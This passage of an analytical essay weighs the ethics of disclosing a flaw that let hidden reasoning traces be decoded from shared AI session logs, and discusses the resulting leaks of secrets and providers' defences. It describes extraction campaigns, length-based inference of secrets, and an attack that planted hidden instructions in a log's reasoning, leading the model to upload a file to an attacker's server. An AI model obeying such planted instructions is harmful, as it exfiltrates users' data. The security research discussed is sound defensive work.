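On the public evidence, the case against the providers is stronger than the case against Green. A repair would clearly have stopped this attack, whereas nobody has shown that the attackers read Green's post. But that does not settle whether Green should have published when he did. Anthropic had looked at the problem and decided that it was harmless, so it had little reason to complain when he described it. OpenAI, however, had said that it could not reproduce the flaw, not that the flaw was safe, and Green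 had only just sent the scripts that might have changed its mind.

Green reported the weakness in May, so the usual 90-day deadline would have expired no earlier than July 30, two days after OpenAI stopped the campaign. He could not have known that, and he had some reason to think the flaw was minor. Still, the same flaw affected both companies, so he should have given OpenAI a few more weeks. If it had done nothing by then, publishing would have been a reasonable way to get its attention.

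Panfilov and colleagues handled publication better, because they waited until their attacks no longer worked. But their warning may have come late. They ran their tests in early July, and if theirs was the outside report that OpenAI received in August, it arrived after the campaign was over. A short warning at the start would have been more useful, as with the ChatGPT training data in 2023.

### Decoding strangers' logs

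Panfilov and colleagues decoded logs that people had put online for anyone to read. Those people had not agreed to let anyone read the encrypted parts. They could not read those parts themselves, so they shared them without knowing what they contained.

Researchers should normally test an attack of this kind on made-up secrets, but such a test can show only that a leak is possible. Green's experiments had already shown that, and Anthropic had seen no security implications. Nobody could find out whether real logs contained real secrets without decoding some of them. That justified decoding strangers' logs, but not necessarily all 6,708.

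The team found sensitive items in 328 of the sessions, or 4.9%. A random sample of 600 would probably have included about 30 of these, enough to convince a company that the problem was real, and would have left more than 6,000 sessions unread. Decoding every log was easier to justify if it let someone warn everyone affected.

It is unclear whether anyone warned the owners of the leaked secrets. The team's ethics statement says that they worked in an isolated environment, had a language model classify the secrets, and deleted them immediately after counting them. They also gave their preliminary findings to the websites and the model providers, which may have passed on warnings, but the statement does not mention contacting the owners directly. Deletion protects the owners from the researchers, but not from anyone else who decoded the same logs before the repair. A warning would have protected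 them much better, since a leaked password is easy to replace.

The paper also prints an example of a model repeating a user's API keys, which work like passwords for software. The team hid only the last five characters of each key, though it could have hidden the whole key without readers losing anything.

The headline numbers somewhat overstate what the leak exposed. Much of the personal information belonged to people whom researchers had invented to test AI agents. The genuine sessions still contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. But of the 704 sensitive items that the team recovered from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the log, where anyone could have found them without decoding anything.

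The other 64 are the best evidence of harm from the leak itself. Some may have come from text that users had removed before sharing their logs. Secrets often leaked when a user asked the model to clean up a conversation, because the model listed them in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete. These 64 are also the hardest to verify, since a model that decodes a trace can make mistakes and there is no readable copy to check against. A researcher could test a password by trying it, but that would mean entering a stranger's account.

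Sixty-four items is few for so many logs, but private logs may well contain more, because people are usually more careful with a log they intend to publish than with one that stays on their own computer or a company's servers.

### Whether hiding the reasoning serves users

OpenAI has since made hidden reasoning much harder to extract. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes an internal test of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). At those rates, the 16,000 requests from the peak of the July campaign would have extracted about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one.

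Real attackers may do better than a company's own testers because they can adapt to the new defences. The first figure also needs explaining, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than a month after it stopped the campaign. Either other ways of extracting reasoning still worked, or the test left out some of the protections the model has in normal use.

The new defences also tie each trace to the earlier messages. If a customer edits one of those messages, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed. Green had asked for a fix of this general kind in May. This fix cannot stop every leak, because encryption hides a trace's content but not its length. Green showed that a user could sometimes work out a secret in an app's instructions from how long the model reasoned about it.

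O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning. Customers pay for the hidden tokens, and they may need to read them to notice when an agent stops following instructions, ideally before it deletes something important. This is a serious drawback, but the raw text might help less than he hopes. One GPT-5 trace that Panfilov and colleagues decoded is so clipped and garbled that most readers would struggle to follow it. The summaries that some providers offer are easier to read, but may leave out the sentence that would reveal the problem.

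The companies have a reasonable safety argument for hiding the raw reasoning. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, its visible answer contained harmless advice for carmakers, but its hidden reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves use. A company that showed users the raw reasoning would be under pressure to train its models to keep it presentable, which could make it less useful to the safety staff who read it for signs of misbehavior.

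OpenAI also found that models trained on exact traces outperformed models trained on summaries at coding and defensive security work. It presents this as a safety problem, because a copied model could gain hacking skills without OpenAI's safeguards. The finding is an equally good commercial reason to keep the traces secret, and it doesn't show which reason matters more to the company.

Users clearly benefit when strangers cannot read their traces, but they benefit much less from being unable to read their own. They cannot check a log for passwords before sharing it or see whether someone has tampered with it. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant instructions in the hidden reasoning of a shared log. When someone continued the session, the model uploaded a file to the attacker's server, and the readable text contained no sign of the instructions.

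Providers could avoid the problem by keeping all traces on their own servers, but some customers choose encrypted traces because they do not want the provider to store their data. Providers could instead check a log for passwords and keys when a customer asks, without revealing the rest of the reasoning. Without such a service, people who publish logs should remove the encrypted blocks first, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend for any session where the model saw private information.
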